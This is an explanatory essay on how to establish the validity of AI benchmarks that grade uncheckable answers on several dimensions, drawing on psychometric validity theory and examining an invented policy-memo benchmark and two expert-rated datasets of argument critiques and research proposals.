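# Validity of AI benchmarks with uncheckable answers and several grading dimensions

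## What validity means when an answer cannot be checked

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses, and people use it to compare AI systems or track their progress. Most benchmarks score against known answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, which passes a response only if it equals the stored answer. Other benchmarks ask for work that has no stored answer, such as a philosophical critique, a research proposal or a legal memo, and some grade it on several qualities.

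For example, a language model reads a short text defending utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, and writes a paragraph against it. A grader reads both and scores the paragraph 0.8 for strength and 0.5 for centrality, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The question of validity is what could show that those scores are right.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives exact definitions of centrality and strength in its scoring instructions. Centrality is the proportion of the position that would fall if the attacked claims were false. Strength is the proportion by which the critique refutes those claims. A product of 0.4 means that the critique should remove 40% of the confidence of a reader who had found the position compelling. That figure is precise enough to be wrong, but there is no record of the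 correct figure to check it against.

### The terms

The construct is the quality that a benchmark's makers want to measure, here perhaps skill at criticising arguments. Nobody observes it directly, so people infer it from what a system writes. A dimension is one separately scored aspect of a response, such as strength, centrality or clarity, and a rubric is the written criteria a grader uses to score it. The grader may be a person or a large language model, called an LLM judge. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of the benchmarks used an LLM judge for at least part of the scoring and 13.0% used human ratings.

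An answer key is the standard a response is graded against. For an addition problem, it is the correct total. A critique of utilitarianism has no such key, so benchmark makers use expert ratings instead. The experts rate either the critique itself or similar critiques that are used to test the grader.

Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same with another rating, another rater or another sample of items. Construct validity, or validity, is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. A score can easily be very reliable and have no validity. A grader that awards 0.1 for strength for every twenty words would give 0.8 to a 160-word critique that misreads the text from its opening line, and 0.2 to a 40-word critique that exposes a contradiction between two premises. Every run and every copy of the grader would give the same results,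 so the scores are perfectly reliable, but they rank the critiques in the wrong order. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent but useless.

Collecting more ratings does not remove a bias that all the ratings share. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) write each reading of a person's height as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches h. If every reading also contains a constant bias b, the average approaches h + b however many readings there are, and their spread does not reveal b. Bias can also differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more, so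 the reports distort the comparison between the groups as well as the average height reported for each. Similarly, a grader that overrates long answers would distort a comparison between a terse model and a wordy one.

We can detect bias in height measurements by checking them against a better ruler. For writing, the standard we could use depends on why the writing is hard to check.

### Three situations

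Some answers can be checked, but only at great expense. If a legal memo cites twelve cases, a lawyer can find out in an afternoon whether they exist and whether they support the memo's claims. A benchmark's makers may be unable to pay for that check on every memo, but they can pay for it on fifty and measure how often a cheaper grader agrees with the lawyer. Psychologists call this kind of study concurrent validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) illustrates it with a multiple-choice spelling test meant to replace dictation. The same people take both tests, and their results are compared.

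Other answers will become checkable later. For example, a research proposal predicts that an experiment will show an effect, and somebody runs the experiment a year after the proposal is graded. The score can then be compared with the outcome. Cronbach and Meehl use the term predictive validity for this case. The outcome can be poor evidence about any single proposal, since a careful experiment may find nothing and a careless one may find an effect by chance, but several hundred outcomes are much better evidence about the grader.

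Other questions have no widely accepted method for checking their answers. Cooper and colleagues call these conceptual questions, and describe them as ones where a true answer is not realistically within reach but people still seem to make progress by arguing. They include most of ethics and disputes about free will and consciousness. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) add questions that users ask language models every day, such as whether a ballot measure is worth its cost, and note that accuracy is undefined for these.

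An answer is uncheckable if neither the truth nor an agreed method of establishing it is available at the time of grading. Difficulty alone does not make an answer uncheckable. Mathematicians, for example, can agree that a proof or a disproof would settle a conjecture long before anyone has found either. A forecast becomes checkable on a known date, but nobody knows when, or whether, a critique of utilitarianism will.

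A document often mixes these situations. The legal memo contains citations, a forecast of the court's ruling, and perhaps a claim that judges should read the statute in light of its purpose. Cooper and colleagues find the same mixture in the theory of voting, where a mathematician can establish whether axioms are inconsistent but not which properties a voting rule should have. A benchmark that combines these parts into one score therefore makes it hard to tell how much of the score anyone could verify. Its makers would do better to sort the claims in a response before choosing how to grade them.

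### The regress of verification

An expert's rating of 0.75 supports the 0.8 only if the expert's ratings track strength. One could test this by comparing them with ratings from a second expert, a panel, or the same panel after a day of discussion, but each new standard would be open to the same doubt. The memo's citations can be settled by checking the law reports, whereas any method of verifying the critique would itself need verifying, and people have no agreed method for that either.

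Cronbach and Meehl called this problem the "infinite frustration" of tying every criterion to some more ultimate one. In their example, patients take a test that involves copying figures. A psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in one of the figures have a trait called compulsive rigidity, and uses psychiatrists' ratings of the trait as the standard. One psychiatrist has rated an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl say that, on the face of it, counting dots is as good a sample of rigid behaviour as straightening blotters. If several such tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, the proper conclusion is that they have some factor in common, not that one of them is the standard for judging the rest.

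The same conclusion holds if an LLM judge replaces the dot-counting and a philosopher replaces the psychiatrist. High agreement between the judge and the philosopher shows that both respond to something in common, which may be the quality of the argument or its fluency. The philosopher's training is a good reason to give the philosopher's ratings more weight, but the correlation doesn't establish that reason, so it needs separate support.

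Measurement is possible despite the regress, as the history of the thermometer shows. At first people could judge heat only by touch, which is unreliable. They noticed that a column of mercury rose when things felt hotter, and observers agreed more about the column than about how things felt. The column also revealed regularities in nature. Samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost in a straight line with the reading. By the time the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands, nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touch. Cronbach and Meehl call this process lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, and they think it legitimate. They say intelligence testing developed in the same way. Its early scales were accepted because they agreed with schoolteachers' judgements, and psychologists later trusted the test over the teachers where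 the two conflicted.

Cronbach and Meehl base construct validity on the web of regularities that a measure takes part in, which they call a nomological network. They describe a hypothetical test that might measure proneness to anxiety. It correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam, 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes it fairly safe to reject the idea that the test measures academic ambition. No single figure proves that the test measures proneness to anxiety, but together they leave fewer plausible alternatives.

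The web is thin for the strength of a philosophical critique. We would expect strong critiques to survive a good reply more often than weak ones, and a critique to lose strength when someone deletes its main premise, but we have few other expectations like these and little comparable to melting points. The method also requires its users to share the web. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists, one who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. Philosophers who disagree about whether an appeal to intuition can refute a theory have much the same problem when they interpret a score for strength.

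### What exactly is valid

The 1955 paper grew out of an American Psychological Association committee's work on what testers should investigate before publishing a test. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later expanded its idea into a general theory. Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, rather than to the test itself. We therefore can't judge whether a benchmark is valid until somebody states what its score is supposed to mean. Scores for critiques might support the claim that one model criticises short philosophical texts better than another, but not the claim that it gives good moral advice. The support also comes in degrees and changes with new findings, as Messick (1990) notes in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*.

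An assessment can leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation, or let something irrelevant affect the scores, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. He holds that every assessment has both problems. Whether something is irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined. Skill at explaining mathematics might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, whether clear prose should raise the score of a critique depends on how the ability being tested is defined.

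*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects most of this. It holds that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the outcome. Validity is then a property of instruments, whereas for Messick it is a property of inferences, as Hood (2009) explains in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*. On the causal view, the 0.8 can measure a critique's strength only if that strength exists apart from what raters say about it. If it does not, the score may still predict what a certain panel would say, but there is no further attribute for it to measure.

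The causal view is useful even to someone who cannot answer that question. If the strong critiques in a dataset happen to be the long ones, a grader that only counts words will correlate very well with expert ratings of strength, even though strength has no part in producing its scores. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study how an attribute affects the score, rather than how the attribute correlates with other attributes. Messick's theory can also justify rejecting the word-counting grader, because it requires evidence against rival explanations, but it points less directly to the experiment of changing only a critique's strength and checking whether the score changes. A benchmark builder can use Borsboom's approach to test graders while still wording claims as Messick would, with no disadvantage.

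Jacobs and Wallach brought this body of theory to machine learning. They argue that computer scientists tend to confuse a construct with its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number. One of their examples is COMPAS, software that scores the risk that a defendant in the US justice system will reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which misses people who reoffend without being arrested and includes people the police arrest by mistake. Jacobs and Wallach also warn that people disagree about what some constructs mean. They argue that many disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness are disputes about values, which better measurement will not settle. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

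### Where the scores can go wrong

When an answer can't be checked, whatever replaces the answer key may measure something other than the construct. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem in an ordinary test of skill at interpreting data, where scores depended heavily on how readily people chose "probably true" over "certainly true", whatever the question was about. Experts who rate critiques may favour conclusions they already hold, and a grader that closely matches the experts will then reproduce that bias along with their insight. An LLM judge may favour a confident tone.

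When a benchmark scores several dimensions, the scores may also carry less information than their names suggest, or different information. A grader's general impression can influence every score, which psychologists call halo, and dimensions with distinct names can behave as one, which is called factor collapse. Cronbach and Meehl caution that high internal consistency, meaning that scores rise and fall together, may lower validity unless the theory of the construct calls for it.

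Strength and centrality scores can also be ambiguous, even when the grader is careful. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a critic faults approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, for failing a criterion that the critic calls extremely important but that in fact matters little. If the target is the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion, the critique is central but weak. If the target is only the claim that it meets this one, the critique is strong but marginal. The text does not settle which reading is correct, and this ambiguity is so common that Cooper and colleagues compare only the product of the two scores. Two graders could therefore agree on how much damage the critique of utilitarianism does, yet one could give it 0.8 for strength and 0.5 for centrality while the other gives it 0.5 and 0.8.

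## Stating what the score is meant to show

Benchmark makers can remove some of this ambiguity by writing down what a score should show before they collect any scores. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, set out a method for doing this with educational tests. Many different studies could help check whether people are reading a test score correctly, and Kane warns that testers with no guidance tend to pick the convenient ones. For a benchmark, the convenient study is often to run the grader twice and report that the scores agree, which doesn't show whether people are reading them correctly.

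Kane proposes writing out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, which he calls the interpretive argument, and then looking for evidence on its most doubtful assumptions. His example is a college that uses an algebra test to decide which students can start calculus and which must take a remedial course first. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra the course uses, and that the pass mark separates students who are ready from those who are not. It also assumes, usually without saying so, that the remedial course works and that students who pass the test would gain little from that course. Hardly anyone doubts that calculus requires algebra, so a study of the pass mark would be more useful than further evidence for that assumption.

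Writing out the argument also shows which conclusions a failed check undermines. If the calculus teacher covers the necessary algebra anyway, the test is a poor guide to readiness for calculus but may still measure algebra. If the questions are so wordy that they test reading, conclusions about both algebra and readiness are doubtful.

### An invented benchmark

Suppose 10 AI systems each write a memo on the same 100 policy questions, one of which is whether a city of 200,000 people should make its buses free. A grader scores each of the 1,000 memos from 0 to 10 on three dimensions. Accuracy is how correct the memo's facts and evidence are, depth is how well it works through the considerations that matter to the decision, and clarity is how easily a busy official could follow it. There is no answer key for whether the buses should be free, although anyone with the city's accounts can check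 what a memo says about fare revenue.

The makers could claim that experts would prefer the memos from higher-scoring systems, or make the stronger claim that those memos give better advice. Both claims are too vague to test. The makers could make the first more precise by naming the experts and the comparison. For example, they could claim that officials with ten years' experience in the field, shown two memos on the same question, would more often choose the one from the higher-scoring system. The second claim needs a standard for "better", such as how well the resulting decisions serve the city's stated goals. Free buses might suit a city that wants to help poor residents travel, but not one that mainly wants to cut spending.

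People can check the weak claim directly, without knowing whether the buses should be free. The makers recruit experts and show them pairs of memos on new questions, hiding which system wrote each memo. If the experts choose the higher-scoring system's memo in 150 of 200 pairs, the claim has good support, whereas 100 of 200 would be no better than chance.

Those 150 choices support the strong claim only if experts tend to prefer better advice. Suppose more frequent buses would help this city's riders more than free fares would, but most of the experts have long favoured free fares. They may prefer the memo that argues well for free fares, even though its advice is worse. To support the strong claim, the makers need evidence from outcomes or separate reasons to trust the experts on this kind of question. The strong claim could also be true while the weak one is false, since experts might dislike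 a blunt memo whose advice is right. A larger panel would therefore make the makers more confident in the weak claim but wouldn't add support for the strong one.

Kane describes a similar choice for a test in which people read passages and answer questions about them. Testers could interpret the scores as measuring skill at answering such questions, reading comprehension, or intelligence. The narrowest interpretation is the easiest to defend and probably the least interesting. An official choosing a system for city hall wants a broader interpretation, but the benchmark's makers may only be able to support the narrowest.

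### From a memo to a decision

Kane's later work divides the reasoning into four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a guide for people who assess health professionals, lists the evidence each inference needs. It advises testers to write down as many assumptions as possible, rank them by how worrying they are, and plan how to test them, much as a scientist states a hypothesis before an experiment.

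The scoring inference goes from the response to its score. A 7 for depth on the bus memo should reflect how well the memo works through the considerations. Evidence for this inference includes how the makers wrote and tried out the rubric and how they chose and trained the graders. The inference would fail if, for example, adding headings to an otherwise unchanged memo raised its depth score. This step is often trivial with a sound answer key, but without one, much of the risk of error arises here, and later steps can't correct those errors.

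Generalisation is the inference from observed scores to a system's expected score on similar tasks. Kane notes that we say "John got a 60" without mentioning the date, the room or the examiner, because we assume that the result would have been much the same with others. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that are enough to justify this inference: the test items were not used to build the system, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them.

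The last condition depends partly on the number of questions. Suppose system A averages 7.3 for depth and system B averages 7.0, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 2 points from question to question. With 100 questions, the standard error of the average gap is 2/√100 = 0.2, so a 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, and B might be as good as A. With 400 questions, the standard error would be 0.1 and the interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.5. More questions would not help if the makers had taken them all from a debating website and wanted to generalise to the questions that officials ask. Likewise, if one grader scores every memo, the makers can generalise from the averages to other questions but not to other graders.

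Extrapolation is the inference from expected scores on the test to performance outside it. Outside the test, officials may attach a hundred pages of background, leave out an important fact or ask for a second draft. Cook and Hatala suggest comparing test scores with scores from realistic settings, and checking whether experts outscore novices. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a check on ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When researchers rebuilt the dataset by the original method, systems performed about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet gives much stronger support for claims about which system is better than for claims about how often a system will be right.

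That check is harder to repeat for memos. The new photographs came with labels, but new memos need a grader, and if the makers use the same one again, its biases will also affect the new scores. The ranking could then stay the same because the grader favors A's style in both settings.

The decision step goes from performance to action, and it can fail even when the earlier steps are sound. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, yet is no longer widely recommended for screening. Many men without cancer have high readings, testing leads to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not improve the outcome. Similarly, A might write the best memos but cost more than the improvement is worth, or its memos might be so readable that officials stop reading the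 underlying evidence. This step needs evidence about the consequences of the action and the alternatives to it.

### Where the steps join

Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, where one failure can be enough to stop anyone crossing. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that inferences can each be sound and still not connect. In one of his examples, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when it is given the relevant texts. Separately, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for the law itself. These figures do not establish that the final memos are nearly always sound. If the product misses the decisive case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in front of them, a fifth of the memos are seriously defective even though both figures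 are correct.

Reynolds recommends comparing studies on five points before combining them: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Our invented benchmark tests a system that receives only a question, whereas the city might buy a product that searches its own records, and a staff member would edit each memo. The system and the product share a brand name but differ on at least the first three points.

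Even studies that match on all five can mislead. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the defects in drafts across all systems, but high-scoring systems make subtler errors, which reviewers catch less often. Anyone who applies the 90% average to those systems will underestimate the number of errors left in their final memos.

A city can avoid some of these joins by collecting a sample of its own edited memos and having specialists look for defects in them. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study takes the place of the benchmark instead of confirming it. The study could justify using the product in that office without showing anything about the system's general ability to give advice. The specialists' judgement on uncheckable questions would still need support, but the city would have fewer assumptions to defend.

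When the evidence supports only part of a claim, Freiesleben and Zezulka tell researchers to narrow the claim and test it again. The memo benchmark's developers might start with "these systems give good policy advice" and narrow it to "experts in these fields prefer A's memos to B's on short questions". Kane also allows testers to revise an interpretation after seeing the results. If the original claim is in writing, readers can see what changed.

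### What benchmark makers write down

The review by Bean and colleagues shows how far published benchmarks follow this practice. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for papers on language model benchmarks left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

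One reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories. Forty-six randomly chosen papers were reviewed twice. Average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean two reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. The percentages are therefore approximate, particularly where a question called for judgement.

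Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers usually could not tell whether a gap like the one between A and B was due to chance.

The reviewers judged that authors' claims stayed within the scope of their definitions 435 times and exceeded it 18 times. This is limited reassurance, because a loose definition is easy to stay within. A contested definition is not a fault in itself, and almost any definition of "good advice" will be contested. Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what the concept excludes, for instance that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. The memo benchmark's definition of depth could similarly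 exclude agreement with the grader's politics.

The review ends with eight recommendations. Most of them apply to uncheckable answers, but some rely on knowing which responses are right.

| Recommendation | What it means for the memo benchmark |
|---|---|
| Define the construct | Applies in full, since no answer key fills the gaps in a vague definition |
| Measure only the construct | Applies, but nobody knows the correct score, so irrelevant influences are harder to spot |
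| Build a representative set of tasks | Applies in full |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Applies in full, and extends to reused expert ratings |
| Prepare for contamination, in which a system has seen the test material in training | Partly assumes a key, since the usual worry is memorised answers, but a system may also have seen model memos or the rubric |
| Use statistics to compare systems | Applies, with variation between graders as well as between questions |
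| Analyse the errors | Assumes a key, since someone must know which responses are errors |
| Justify construct validity | Applies in full, and is harder to do |

Bean and colleagues' advice on statistics is the most directly useful here. They ask authors to describe their human raters and to keep the variation in subjective ratings instead of reducing the ratings to a single figure. If five experts give the bus memo 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 for depth, the average of 5.4 hides a disagreement that may be about what depth means.

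Error analysis needs the most adaptation. In a mathematics benchmark, researchers can collect the wrong answers and ask whether the systems failed at arithmetic or misread the question. But a memo may get a low score because it is bad or because the grader underrated it. The benchmark's makers can still study the low scores, but they have to look for the grader's errors as well as the system's.

### Leaving something out and letting something in

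A definition also helps readers notice when the scores miss part of the construct. Messick calls this construct underrepresentation, and the memo benchmark has this problem if it leaves out part of what makes advice good. Accuracy, depth and clarity do not explicitly cover whether the city has the legal power to abolish fares, or whether the memo states how uncertain its forecast of passenger numbers is. A memo could score 9 on all three dimensions and recommend something the city cannot do. The choice of questions can also leave out part of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses its questions would not show how systems handle larger numbers. Similarly, if all 100 policy questions are neatly worded, the memo benchmark does not test whether a system notices that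 an official has asked the wrong question.

Kane's wordy algebra test has the opposite fault, construct-irrelevant variance, because weak readers lose marks for their reading. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required a structured response format, which is itself difficult for some systems. They recommend testing such skills separately, so that a system that reasons well but formats badly does not look like a poor reasoner.

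The obvious danger with memos is that the grader rewards length. Suppose it adds half a point for depth for every extra 200 words, whatever they contain. If A's memos average 600 words and B's average 1,000, B gains one point over A. Even if A deserved to score 0.6 points higher than B, it would score 0.4 points lower.

The makers could not safely correct this bias by subtracting half a point from each score for every 200 words unless they already knew how large the bias was. Covering five considerations takes more words than covering two, so some of the link between length and depth is probably genuine, and a correction based on the overall link would penalise memos for being thorough. An experiment that pads a memo without adding content could help separate the bias from the genuine link.

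Whether the effect of length is a fault depends on which claim the makers wrote down. If experts prefer longer memos, a grader that rewards length may predict their choices better, which supports the weak claim. Under the strong claim, the same half point is an error unless the extra words improve the advice. The choice of claim also affects whether an omission matters. If experts never consider whether the city has the legal power to act, leaving this out doesn't make it harder to predict their preferences, but it could ruin the advice.

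Fixing one fault can make the other worse. The makers could replace the depth score with a count of how many items on a fixed list the memo mentions, which would leave the grader less room to reward style. But a memo that raised an important consideration missing from the list would get no credit for it. Bean and colleagues describe a similar trade-off with multiple-choice questions, which are easier to score than free text but rarely resemble real use.

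## Using expert judgement as the answer key

Two recent benchmarks use expert ratings as an answer key to test whether an AI system can judge a piece of work as experts would. Their makers published enough about the raters to show how much each key depends on one person's opinion.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset by Cooper and colleagues, pairs texts that defend a position with critiques of those texts. Researchers rated the critiques. A system under test rates them too, and it scores higher the closer its ratings are to the researchers'.

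Nobody can write an answer key for whether utilitarianism is true, but Cooper and colleagues think people can still tell good arguments about it from bad ones. They think an argument is easier to judge than the conclusion it bears on, especially when the rater sees the text it responds to, and that it is sometimes easier to judge one aspect at a time. One of their examples is the objection that utilitarianism struggles when the amount of happiness at stake is infinite. This is a sensible reply to someone who defends the theory without restriction, but it is nearly irrelevant if the defender has limited the theory to finite cases. A rater can see that without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

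Cooper and colleagues also assume that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions, but the ratings cannot test this assumption. As evidence that people can judge arguments, they point out that philosophers have settled few major debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important. That agreement may partly reflect shared training, since both sides read the same textbooks.

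A rater can sometimes defend a score step by step. The dataset includes a supposed derivation of a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength, while Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, gave it 0.9. The critique is weak because the first premise only reports what someone believes, and a person can accept the report without accepting any moral claim. The moral content enters with the second premise. A reader who doubts the experts can follow this reasoning and see that the model was wrong.

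Raters score seven dimensions from 0 to 1. Besides strength and centrality, they score correctness (the proportion of the critique that is true), clarity (how well a careful reader can tell what it means), dead weight (how much of it contributes nothing to the argument) and single issue (whether it sticks to one objection). The seventh is an overall score, for which raters start from strength times centrality and adjust up or down for insight, errors and the like. Some of these dimensions overlap by design.

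The rubric contains many detailed rules. Adding a false claim to a good critique lowers its correctness score but usually not its strength score. A critique gets no credit for strength by saying that most philosophers reject a view. If the position text is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. These rules settle questions that experts might otherwise answer differently, but they also make the answer key depend on its makers' choices. For example, another team could reasonably give a critique some credit for citing what most specialists think.

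The key also depends heavily on one person. Emery Cooper, the lead author of the September 2025 paper, supplied 946 of its 1,458 ratings, which cover 951 critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset from August 2026, with 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of those arguments. Since there are only 679 more ratings than arguments, at least 782 arguments, more than half, have a single rating. On those arguments, a model's score measures how closely it agrees with one well-informed person.

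The raters do not see who or what wrote a critique, although they can often tell when a language model did. Rating a short text and its critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes. When two raters differ widely, they discuss the case, and either may add a revised rating with a reason for the change. The original rating stays on record.

### What the LMCA raters agreed on

To check the quality of the ratings, Cooper and colleagues had four researchers rate the same 52 critiques from the earlier version of the dataset. A fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. All six worked independently, then spent seven to eight hours over two meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the text, not just because others disagreed.

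The table gives the average gap between various ratings and the panel's final average. The gap is a weighted average of the differences on each dimension, so 0 would be a perfect match.

| Ratings | Average gap from the panel's final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
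| Cooper, after rechecking alone | 0.077 |
| GPT-5, the best model at the time | 0.169 |

The gaps after discussion are slightly understated, because each rater's final scores are part of the average. Cooper's two rows are more informative, and they show that rechecking cut the gap by more than a third before Cooper had seen anyone else's ratings. Cooper could consult the judgements of the best LLM judges while rechecking, but these seemed to add little beyond the second look itself. Much of the error in a single rating therefore seems to come from haste or oversight, which a benchmark's makers can reduce without arranging discussions between raters.

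The raters most often disagreed because they read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critique. Large gaps in correctness scores often arose because a rater had misjudged by eye what proportion of the claims were true, and these were easy to fix. After the meetings, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion came to agree closely on its strength, as the project's main assumption predicts.

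Three disagreements stayed large. One was about a critique of a text arguing that lack of money doesn't reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removes their legs at birth, and says it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Its overall ratings ran from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the rater found the comparison. Another was about a critique of a proposal to relocate households until every district matches the country's ethnic proportions. The critique says people have a right to choose where they live. Its overall ratings ran from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing this would already have taken that objection into account.

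### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI systems can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers, instead of asking them to score a single proposal. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the benchmark's 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts describing a research problem. Baig, Joren and Benton then recruited 10 AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience.

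Four researchers judged the proposals for each prompt. Each gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical language model output) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher revised their scores. The two pairs did not talk to each other, so Baig and colleagues could use each pair as held-out researchers for the other, meaning people whose views the other pair's discussion had not influenced.

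Before the discussions, held-out researchers agreed with 53% of a researcher's preferences, barely better than chance. After the discussions, they agreed with 68% of the preferences that the researcher held with strong confidence. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised agreement further, from 64% to 79% for proposals written for different prompts, which supply most of the final benchmark.

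The benchmark therefore keeps a pair of proposals only if one researcher scored them at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. That researcher's preference becomes the gold label. This rule left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues capped each proposal at 10 appearances. The final benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 gold labels, and one of them supplied 38.

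To estimate how well a human expert would do, Baig and colleagues compared the gold labels with the held-out researchers' scores. Often no held-out researcher had rated both proposals in a pair, so the team drew a score for each proposal from someone who had rated it and compared the two. This comparison matched the gold label 77% of the time on 85 pairs, and the other seven were ties. The estimate ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs are dropped to meet the cap. Removing the four most frequent proposals leaves 52 pairs and an estimate of about 70%.

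Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested, chose the gold label 60% of the time. Kimi K3 followed with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Someone tossing a coin for each of 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts, so most of the ranking could be luck. Fable 5 did improve with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

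Baig and colleagues found two main causes of failure. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the probabilities some models gave by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed to judge the idea itself. Fit to the prompt drove 42% of the models' written justifications when both proposals came from the same prompt, compared with 5% when the prompts differed. Hiding the prompt raised five models' accuracy on the 18 same-prompt pairs by an average of 17 points.

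Baig and colleagues also asked five models to compare the proposals for novelty alone. The models' answers correlated between 0.36 and 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but hardly at all with the models' own overall preferences. The models could apparently recognise something that the researchers rewarded, but gave it little weight. This result is harder to classify as a failure than the earlier ones, because the answer key could be at fault if safety researchers overvalue novelty.

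The instructions in the main test tell the model to predict the taste of one particular researcher, so a system could do well by learning that person's habits. When models were given examples of past ratings, they often did something like this, checking which techniques a given researcher tended to favour. In a separate run that asked for the model's own judgement, Claude Opus 5 scored 62%, up from 51%. A high score on the main test might therefore reflect skill at predicting a colleague's opinion or skill at judging a proposal.

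### The noise ceiling

Expert ratings contain errors, so even a system that judged every item perfectly would not match them exactly. The noise ceiling is the highest expected score such a system could achieve.

Suppose a response has a true quality T, and the key records K = T + E, where E is an error unrelated to T. The variance of the key is then var(T) + var(E). The key's reliability, ρ, is the share of that variance that comes from real differences in quality:

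ρ = var(T) / var(K)

A perfect system reports T. The covariance of T and K is simply var(T), because the error is unrelated to T. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

corr(T, K) = var(T) / √(var(T) × var(K)) = √(var(T) / var(K)) = √ρ

A perfect system's expected correlation with the key is the square root of the key's reliability, ρ. Benchmark makers can estimate ρ by having two people rate the same items, because the correlation between their ratings equals ρ if their errors are unrelated and of the same typical size. If the key comes from one rater with a reliability of 0.60, a perfect system's expected correlation with it is √0.60, or about 0.77.

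A perfect system would therefore agree with an expert more closely (0.77) than a second expert does (0.60). A system that reaches 0.70 would track quality better than a single expert does, provided its errors are unrelated to the expert's.

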